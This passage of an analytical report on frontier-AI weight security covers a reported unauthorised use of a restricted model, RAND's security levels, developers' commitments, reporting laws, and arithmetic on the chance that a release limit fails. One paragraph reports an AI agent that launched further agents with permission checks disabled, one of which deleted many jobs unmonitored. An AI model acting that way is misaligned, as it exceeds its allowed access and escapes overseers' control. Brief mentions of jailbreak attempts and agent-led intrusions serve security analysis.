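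With enough answers from a stronger model, a developer can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Anthropic warned in June that distilling Fable 5 could spread nearly the same abilities without its safeguards. Three people making websites are unlikely to have collected enough answers for this, and the stronger model's developer is more likely to notice someone who sends millions of requests.

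### Does the incident show that restraint fails?

David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and every new partner made a lapse more likely. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail.

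Lindner's arithmetic is sound, but the unauthorised users reportedly got in through a contractor hired to evaluate models, not through a Glasswing partner. Counting the partners therefore understates the number of people who might let someone in. A developer that takes safety seriously may even have more such people, because it pays outsiders to look for dangers before release. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies.

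Lindner went further and concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it, and the consequences would depend heavily on whether China had gained access to the model or obtained its weights. A spy with a working login could use the model until someone noticed, while one with the weights could use it indefinitely. The group's success with a contractor's access is little evidence of how hard the weights would be to steal.

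The opposite reading is that the restriction achieved its most important aim, because the public never got the model. Unauthorised users had used it for two or three weeks when Anthropic shut them out. The Next Web took a position in between, writing that the access undermined the idea of a head start "without entirely defeating it" and that the vendor's security had failed as much as Anthropic's control of its model.

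Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two promises. Anthropic promised that only chosen organisations would use Mythos Preview, and it failed to keep that promise for even a day. Developers who agree not to release dangerous models promise only that the weights will stay out of public hands, and Mythos Preview's weights apparently did. If one of the ten developers in the earlier example had suffered the same incident, the other nine would still have had good reason to withhold their models.

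That makes the second reading the better one for a limit on open release, though luck played a part. These users were curious, and they talked to a journalist. A quieter group with worse intentions might have kept its access for months and used it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic could then have regained control of the model but not undone the attacks.

Developers can reduce the risk from contractors, because most evaluators can work through a hosted service and don't need a copy of the weights. A developer can also limit each contractor's account to the models the job requires. When research does need the weights, the developer has to trust an outside party with a copy, as Mistral did.

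### How much time the restriction bought

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, but has different safeguards. Separate AI systems check users' requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, distillation, or most topics in biology and chemistry, they send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

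A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the explanation may be that the company had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. It admitted that Fable 5 would refuse harmless questions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses all the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short test.

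The nine weeks were useful because the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But Anthropic acknowledged that the slow part was now the human work of verifying and reporting flaws and writing and installing fixes. Many of those flaws were probably still unfixed when Fable 5 came out.

The restriction did not end after nine weeks, because Fable 5 gave its users the model's general abilities without most of the dangerous ones. In November 2026, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2, the latest version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations. The weights of all these models remained private. Fable 5's safeguards depend on that, since anyone running a copy without the safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

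How long such a restriction keeps the ability from the public depends mostly on other developers. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release those models without safeguards. By November, Anthropic's own comparison listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a hacking test and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%, although each company's score came from different tasks. OpenAI also limits unrestricted use of its hacking models to vetted users, so a rival catching up did not by itself give the public the ability, as publishing a model's weights would. If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimated, withholding Mythos Preview's weights would keep its abilities from the public until early 2027 at the latest. A leak on the day of the announcement would have removed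 nearly all of that delay, whereas the unauthorised use shortened it by at most three weeks.

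## How well developers that restrict their models protect the weights

The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026 did not obtain its weights, but as far as anyone knows they did not try to. Whether a serious thief could have taken the weights depended on how Anthropic and its cloud providers stored them, and outsiders know little about that. Most discussions of weight security use the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 study. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached roughly the third level.

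### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two people who study insider threats. With their help, it listed 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets. RAND included a method without public evidence of its use only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to work, or if several of them vouched for cases that had stayed secret.

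The ways to steal model weights fall into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking, in which an intruder exploits a software flaw, obtains an employee's login, defeats the system that checks logins, or goes around the main defences, for example by finding a poorly protected second copy. The fifth is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software and distillation. The sixth covers unusual ways of reaching data, such as wiretaps and picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. The last three are physical entry (including a military takeover), attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people. A spy agency may, for example, bribe or blackmail an employee or plant an agent in a job.

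Strong defenses against one group of attacks do not protect a developer against the others. A developer with perfectly secure software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Fireworks AI had two breaches within three weeks, one through stolen credentials and the other through a supplier. The list fits the LLaMA and miqu leaks less well, because Meta and Mistral had handed over the files themselves.

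RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and scored how feasible each attack route was for each class. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered those eight.

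The experts mostly agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed about states. RAND suspected that its scores for states were too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of state operations they knew of had never become public. The experts agreed more about insiders. They generally considered a developer's own people a significant risk and thought that companies should put serious effort into reducing it.

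### From SL1 to SL5

Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against one class of attacker. RAND lists dozens of measures for the levels, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | A second proof of identity at login; a record of who opens sensitive files |
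| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; a ban on unapproved devices |
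| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when in use by customers; supervision of everyone who enters |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If, for illustration, each layer stopped nine attackers in ten, one in a hundred would get through two layers and one in ten thousand would get through four. The extra layers help this much only if getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the next. Four layers amount to one for an administrator whose password opens them all.

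RAND meant its security levels, SL1 to SL5, as estimates of the minimum that would probably work, not as a certificate. The estimates are less certain at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the equipment did not exist.

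### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below what it takes to keep out a country like China.

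News coverage described level 3 on RAND's scale as good enough against criminals, but left out insiders, whom RAND puts in the same class. A company just below level 3 may be able to stop criminals but not a disgruntled engineer.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because the measures that matter most at SL3 are internal, such as who can read the weights and what happens when they try. An outsider has to infer these from documents and interviews, and could rate them too high or too low. But in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai also judged that the leading companies were broadly at SL3 and not secure enough to stop a state.

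Four months earlier, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had described its protections as a defence against cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to a detailed summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws, and Anthropic conceded that no leading developer could do so yet. The company and its critics therefore largely agree that it could not hold off China, though they disagree about whether it fully meets level 3.

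Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder for three reasons, which ai.rud.is describes as plausible. It keeps renting new data centres from companies whose security varies. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic gets better at catching people who misuse its service or distil its models, stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get an unrestricted model. The third reason is a problem for any developer that restricts access, because more effective restrictions increase the incentive to steal the weights.

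The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on how much data can leave, a rule that two people must approve access, and a list of the programs allowed to run. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not indicate which six. It has an obvious reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also prevent readers from judging how well the controls work.

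One incident in the same report suggests that the term "insider" may need to include AI agents. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring these agents and found out only because the jobs were gone. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so Anthropic would not have noticed a copy in the same way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such machines.

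### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. The agents took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

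The AI startup Cathedral got in through flaws in commercial programs that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration, not through Anthropic's own software. It reached meeting notes, salaries, details of job offers and staff chats about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Washington Post's reporting.

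Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and had seen some customers' contact and account details. It said Cathedral had not touched customers' conversations, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral's researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of their activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off their access that day and told federal officials.

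The two companies then argued about what this meant. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that ordinary business software was enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral was exaggerating the danger to national security, had broken some of the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Each had something to gain from its version, as Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic had recently filed to go public.

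Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

The intrusion is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, because Cathedral apparently didn't get from the sales software to the machines that hold the models. A company has to assume that somebody will break into its sales software eventually, so it matters more whether they can reach those machines from there. It's hard to know how much this case shows, though, because a bounty hunter has to stop where a spy would carry on. Staff chats and a list of who works on what would help someone impersonate or recruit an employee with better access.

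OpenAI had a similar intrusion in 2023, when a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. Here too, no one has reported that the hacker reached the weights.

### Which thieves the promises leave out

Most large developers have published a policy that covers weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by the AI-testing non-profit METR, found that 11 of these policies covered it, while nine defined which capabilities would count as dangerous. Developers differ a great deal in which attackers they promise to keep out.

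Anthropic has been the most explicit about how it protects its weights. It has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 it has applied the third level, ASL-3, to its most capable models. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic described its security measures that month as protection against thieves who don't work for a state. The main additions included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people.

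The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers to stop. But passages quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* show that Anthropic promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk", and excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the standard. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. The policy defined a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights, so the standard did not cover employees who had that access.

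Anthropic's promise covers less than RAND's SL3, which is meant to handle insiders generally. The practical argument for the narrower promise is that somebody has to maintain the machines, and Anthropic couldn't have kept a promise to stop every one of those people from stealing the weights. It is better for a company to state a gap than to hide it, but Anthropic changed the promise only days before it applied.

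Version 3 of the policy, from 2026, appears to be stricter. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry extend this up to and including chief executives, and names RAND's SL4. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the recommendations to the industry in a separate section. The August risk report, published five weeks later, still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope. Anthropic therefore seems to be following a weaker standard than the one it thinks everyone should meet.

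A separate dispute is whether Anthropic can protect its weights from the cloud providers that run its models. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that it is probably breaking this promise, because it probably couldn't stop a provider that set out to steal the weights. The argument's premise is that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. Anthropic's cloud providers are corporations whose staff control the buildings and the machines, and some of these providers build competing models.

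The premise is right, and it applies to any custodian. The conclusion depends on whether "corporate espionage teams" was meant to include a company's own cloud provider, and the post concedes that the wording is a bit ambiguous. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose many others, so it is unlikely to authorize a theft. A rogue administrator at the cloud company is a more realistic worry, and Anthropic can neither vet nor monitor that person.

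OpenAI's promises are less specific. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models that reach its High threshold. It describes kinds of control, such as layered defences and limited access, but does not list the attackers that are out of scope. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it mentioned an insider-risk programme among its protections for the weights. These statements do not make clear whether OpenAI expects to stop an engineer who has access and is working for a foreign government. If the December reviews are right, it is no better able to do so than Anthropic.

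Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 is a low bar for a dangerous model because, as RAND notes, it doesn't address insiders, who are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google may well do better in practice than its framework recommends, though Linwei Ding copied Google's documents unnoticed for months. DeepMind also argued that one developer's security benefits the public much less if the others don't match it, which is equally true of a shared limit on release.

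### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules on weights, and neither sets a level of security.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework if they train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", but developers can choose how much protection to provide. Each violation of the law can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

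SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft on that ground if it knew of no victims, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone gets hurt.

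The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about this. A signatory with a model in the most capable class must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the copying of weights out of its systems, within five days of learning of it. Signatories must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. The duty to protect a model's weights doesn't apply if a more capable model is already publicly downloadable, which makes sense because stealing the weaker one would give the public nothing new.

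The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, so a company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means.

Both sets of reporting rules depend on the developer noticing the theft. Google took more than nineteen months to discover Ding's first uploads, and a five-day deadline would have started only then.

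### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND chose to study weights partly because it thought developers had a decent chance of protecting them. The weight files are very large and can be stored in just a few places, and most employees who use a model don't need to read them.

Large models are harder to steal because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If a thief could copy out one gigabyte a day unnoticed, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, or almost three years, and the model would be out of date by then. A quantised copy a quarter of the size would take about eight months, so the developer has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy.

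A model in use has to send out answers, and stolen data can be hidden among them. A thousand words of English is about six kilobytes, so a service that sends 100 million answers of that length every day sends out about 600 gigabytes. A thief's extra gigabyte would go unnoticed in that total. If the service used 1,000 machines and the developer watched each one, an extra gigabyte from any of them would stand out, because each would normally send only 0.6 gigabytes a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect normal work, and others thought they would get in everyone's way without stopping thieves.

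They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a chip is working on it, so an administrator who controls the machine still can't read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND described this as feasible soon but not yet ready for everyday use. It would also partly address the complaint about cloud providers, because the developer would no longer have to trust everyone who runs the data center.

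The techniques and know-how behind AI models are harder to protect than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to cover them and lists 44 ways they can get out. Know-how is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally reveal it at a conference. The main defence is to limit how many people know all of it, which is hard on researchers because they need to discuss their work with each other.

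A developer's methods are also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of progress would need only an eighth of the computing power for the same performance.

Weights are easier to protect than know-how, which helps a limit on open release because stolen know-how threatens such a limit more slowly. But this advantage depends on developers keeping the weights in few places, and most of their commercial incentives favour spreading them more widely. A model that sells well runs in many data centres, often on several companies' machines, and each data centre is another place to defend.

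### What better protection would cost

Rosen said that real improvement would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow research. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) likewise warned that stronger security might place a heavy burden on the companies.

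Under RAND's SL5 measures, an engineer can't plug in a device to find out why a product has broken down, so the product stays broken. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and working culture, so a company that wants to avoid those measures can find an expert who supports its position.

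On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company in a close race, but it is short compared with the work ahead, since RAND expected some of the measures for the top levels to take years. The delay may help Anthropic fix known problems at its present level, but it can't raise the company from level 3 to level 5.

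A developer could protect a dangerous model far more easily by not selling access to it. Weights that nobody uses can be kept on a disconnected machine in a locked room. But developers who agree not to publish a model normally still want to offer it as a service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview on its own platform and three others. RAND doubted that ordinary commercial products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. An agreement that bans publication but allows sales therefore leaves the weights on internet-connected systems, where they are hardest to defend.

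Developers probably also need government help to reach the highest security levels. RAND thought SL5 would likely require help from the national security community, and Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Constantin noted that the chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks espionage against businesses, told reporters that big technology companies are now targeted in the same way as countries. Countries, though, have intelligence services to protect them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs themselves "could do a lot more" and that the law should require them to.

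Government help is more useful to some developers than to others. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but warns that developers will find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services are known to act against domestic companies. An international limit on release would include developers in such countries, and their security would depend on what their governments wanted.

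Attacks are getting easier to carry out. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help, though no defenders were at work. RAND matched attack routes to classes of attackers based on what each class could do in 2024. If a criminal group can now rent skills that only a state agency had then, measures designed to stop criminals will no longer do so. A developer can stay nominally at "level 3" while its weights become easier to steal every year. Defenders can also use such models to find flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, but a thief needs only one flaw that they missed.

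### The NSA's stolen tools

The US National Security Agency is about as well equipped to keep secrets as any organisation in the world, but it still lost a collection of its own hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting them online. The group tried to auction the rest but got few bids. In April 2017 it gave away some of the most powerful ones, including EternalBlue, which could take over Windows computers.

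The following month other attackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June NotPetya, which also used the tool, destroyed data at companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, before the tool was public, but many computers didn't have it.

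Nobody has established publicly who the Shadow Brokers were or whether they had inside help, but many investigators suspected Russia. If they were right, the case weakens the assumption that weights stolen by getting past level 3 security would stay secret because only states can do that and states keep what they steal. States usually do, but one may publish what it stole if it values embarrassing a rival more than keeping the secret.

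Model weights seem harder to steal than hacking tools like EternalBlue, which were small enough to fit on a memory stick, but a leak of weights could be harder to contain. Microsoft wrote a fix for EternalBlue that protected every computer that installed it from that tool. If somebody published the weights of a model that can find new flaws, software makers could fix each flaw as it turned up, but the people running the model could keep looking for more.

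## How leaks change the chance that a limit on release holds

A shared limit on release can fail because one developer wants to publish its weights or cannot keep them safe. An older idea from economics and another from philosophy both describe groups in which a single member can spoil the outcome for everyone.

### The weakest link and the unilateralist's curse

Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes a low, round island where each inhabitant owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so the height of that stretch determines how well everyone is protected. A limit on release works in much the same way. If ten developers have comparable models and one of those models becomes public, guarding the other nine protects nobody.

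Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about cases where everyone's safety depends on the weakest protection. The person with the lowest sea wall knows that neglecting it will flood the whole island, and so has a good reason to build it up. But this works only if people can see each other's walls, and developers mostly can't see each other's security because they keep the details secret, as Anthropic did in its August risk report. A developer that suspects a rival of poor security has less reason to pay for expensive security to protect the public, though it will still want to keep its product from competitors.

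The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each has to judge whether the action would do more good than harm. It happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the most optimistic person decides.

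An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that publishing a model would do harm, scored as −1, and that each developer estimates this score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 82%, even if none of them is selfish or careless. One remedy is for each developer to defer to the group. If publication required the support of a majority of the ten, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 0.2%.

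Deferring to the group doesn't prevent leaks, because a leak can happen even when every developer has correctly judged that the model should stay private. The developer with the weakest security may sincerely support the limit. NovelAI had strong reasons to protect its image model, but the model leaked within days of its launch.

Leaks also increase the number of people who can act alone. The employee who leaked Mistral's miqu probably thought the public would benefit. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to individuals, and far more individuals than companies can act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that so many teams work on a large model that many people have access to its weights. An agreement among ten chief executives therefore depends on the judgement of everyone with that access.

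### The chance of at least one release

Let p be the chance that a party chooses to release its model in a given year, and q the chance that the weights become public against its wishes. The party keeps the model private only if neither happens, and the chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − q). If the parties' fates are independent, the chance that all of them keep their models private is the product of these terms. The chance of at least one public release is whatever remains:

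P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) × (1 − p₂)(1 − q₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)(1 − qₙ)

This is often shortened to 1 − Π(1 − p)(1 − q), where Π means "multiply over all the parties".

If ten sincere developers (p = 0 for each) each have a 2% chance a year of an involuntary release, the chance that all ten models stay private for a year is 0.98 to the power of 10, or 82%, so the chance of at least one release is 18%. Over five years the exponent is 50, and the chance of at least one release rises to 64%. Every p and q in the table is invented.

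| Case | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sincere developers, q = 2% | 18% | 64% |
| The same, but one also has p = 20% | 35% | 88% |
| Ten sincere developers, q = 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| The same, but one also has p = 20% | 24% | 74% |
| Fifty custodians, q = 1% | 39% | 92% |

The second row includes a reluctant member with a one-in-five chance of publishing each year. If the others win it over completely, the one-year risk falls from 35% to 18%. That is well worth doing, but it removes only about half the risk, because the rest does not depend on any member's willingness to publish.

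The third and fourth rows allow for thieves who keep stolen weights to themselves, as a company or a government usually would. If each developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights but only a quarter of thefts end in publication, q is 0.5% and the one-year risk for ten sincere developers is 5%. The reluctant member then accounts for most of the risk, which falls from 24% to 5% if that member is won over.

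How much attention leaks deserve therefore depends heavily on the share of stolen models that become public, and there are too few known cases to estimate it. Whoever stole NovelAI's models published them, Linwei Ding kept Google's documents to himself, and nobody is known to have published the models that intruders reached at Fireworks AI. The share is presumably much higher for leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights, because they usually leak them by posting the files.

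By the same formula, ten sincere developers have a 90% chance of lasting five years without a release only if each keeps q to about 0.2% a year, or roughly one chance in 475. It would be hard to know whether they had managed it, because two years without a release would be weak evidence of the true value of q. The ten would have a 67% chance of getting through those two years at q = 2%, and a 90% chance at q = 0.5%.

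### More copies and shared suppliers

The risk is higher if other companies hold copies too. If each of the ten developers keeps one copy and places four more with other companies, there are fifty custodians. Even if each custodian has a 1% chance of a public leak in a year, half the rate for developers in the first example, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%.

Halving either the number of copies or the risk of each copy reduces the chance of a leak to 22%. Deleting a copy that nobody needs is usually much easier than halving its risk. Limiting the number of people with access also reduces the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes "least privilege" the first line of defence, which means that only staff who need the weights get access, and only for as long as they need it.

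The formula assumes that leaks at different parties are independent, which is false if the parties share suppliers. Suppose each developer's 2% consists of a 1% risk from its own systems and a 1% risk from a cloud company that all ten use. The chance of at least one release in a year is then about 10%, not 18%, because there are eleven separate 1% risks instead of the equivalent of twenty. But in about one year in a hundred, all ten models get out together. Flawed sales software, like the programs through which Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems, can also create a shared risk for companies that have no cloud provider in common.

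If each party's q is correct, the simple formula therefore overstates the chance of a first release when risks are shared. Other connections between developers can make it understate the risk. A new attack tool can raise every developer's q in the same year. One release can also raise the other developers' p, because they lose sales to a free model and can no longer argue that their own restraint protects anyone. LLaMA's leak seems to have helped the people inside Meta who wanted to publish the next model.

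### How long a leaked model stays ahead

The formula treats every release as equally bad, but a leaked model matters much less if the public can already download something nearly as good. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. On an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

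*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The real gap between open and closed models may be larger, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests after January 2025. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. All these comparisons also use closed models that outsiders can test, whereas a thief might take an unreleased model, which would be further ahead. An average over many tests may also hide a much larger or smaller gap in the ability that makes a model dangerous.

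A short gap supports the objection that leaks aren't worth worrying about, because a leak releases one ageing model while a willing releaser keeps publishing. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced K3.1 Pro in October, with the weights to follow on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Someone who relies on a leaked model gets no such successor from its developer.

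If each of ten developers has a 2% chance of a leak per year (q = 2%), the expected number of leaks is 0.2 a year. If each leaked model is exceptional for four months, leaks remove an expected 0.8 months of the lead per year. A holdout with a 20% chance of deciding in January to publish everything it makes removes an expected 2.4 months, which is 20% of twelve. By this measure the holdout does three times as much damage, although the two are about equally likely to cause a release.

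The argument that leaked models soon become outdated is strong in 2026, when Moonshot and others publish every few months, but much weaker under a shared limit. A leaked model becomes outdated when somebody publishes a better one, and nobody will if every capable developer keeps to the limit. The leaked model then remains the best one in public hands for as long as the limit lasts. A leak in the first year of a five-year limit could therefore make a model public more than four years before an equally good one is released, rather than four months before.

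A leak would not necessarily end a universal limit on release. The parties could stop restricting models no stronger than the leaked one and continue to withhold stronger ones. A holdout that publishes each new model, however, would defeat the revised limit too.

How much a leak matters also depends on the type of danger. A leaked model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as software makers fix the flaws it can find. But one that gives real help with a biological weapon stays about as dangerous until somebody develops better vaccines, detection or controls on materials, so one old copy may be nearly as bad as a steady supply of new ones.

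### The record so far and the cost of hardware

Another objection is that no leak so far has exposed a model that needed to stay private. Mistral called miqu an old model, and Llama 3.1 leaked the day before it was due for release. The first LLaMA was new when it leaked, but within weeks OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4, a much stronger model.

But this record comes mostly from models that developers did not try very hard to guard. A developer that thought a model dangerous would presumably be more careful, which should lower q, but the model would also attract more capable thieves, which should raise it. The past cases can't show which effect is larger, because none involved the weights of a model that its developer had withheld as dangerous.

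The hardware that large models need is a better reason for reassurance. In 2023 people could run the smaller LLaMA models on gaming PCs, but the best open models are now much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a "3T-class" model (about three trillion parameters). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1,500 GB, so holding them would require 19 AI chips with 80 GB of memory each.

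Nvidia's H100 is a common chip of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 19 would cost nearly $600,000. Almost no hobbyist could buy that many, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could, and anyone can rent. One LLaMA user reported paying $1.50 an hour for an 80 GB chip in 2023. At that rate, 19 chips would cost less than $30 an hour.

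The cost of hardware therefore does more to reduce the number of people who use a leaked model than to stop any particular group from using it. This gives real protection against spam or propaganda, where the harm grows with the number of users, but very little against one group planning one attack. Users may not even need their own chips, because commercial hosts sell access to open models by the word, as Featherless did with a descendant of miqu. A reputable host would probably refuse to run a model that governments had declared dangerous, but people could still rent machines without revealing what they were running.

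### Restraint as a reason to steal

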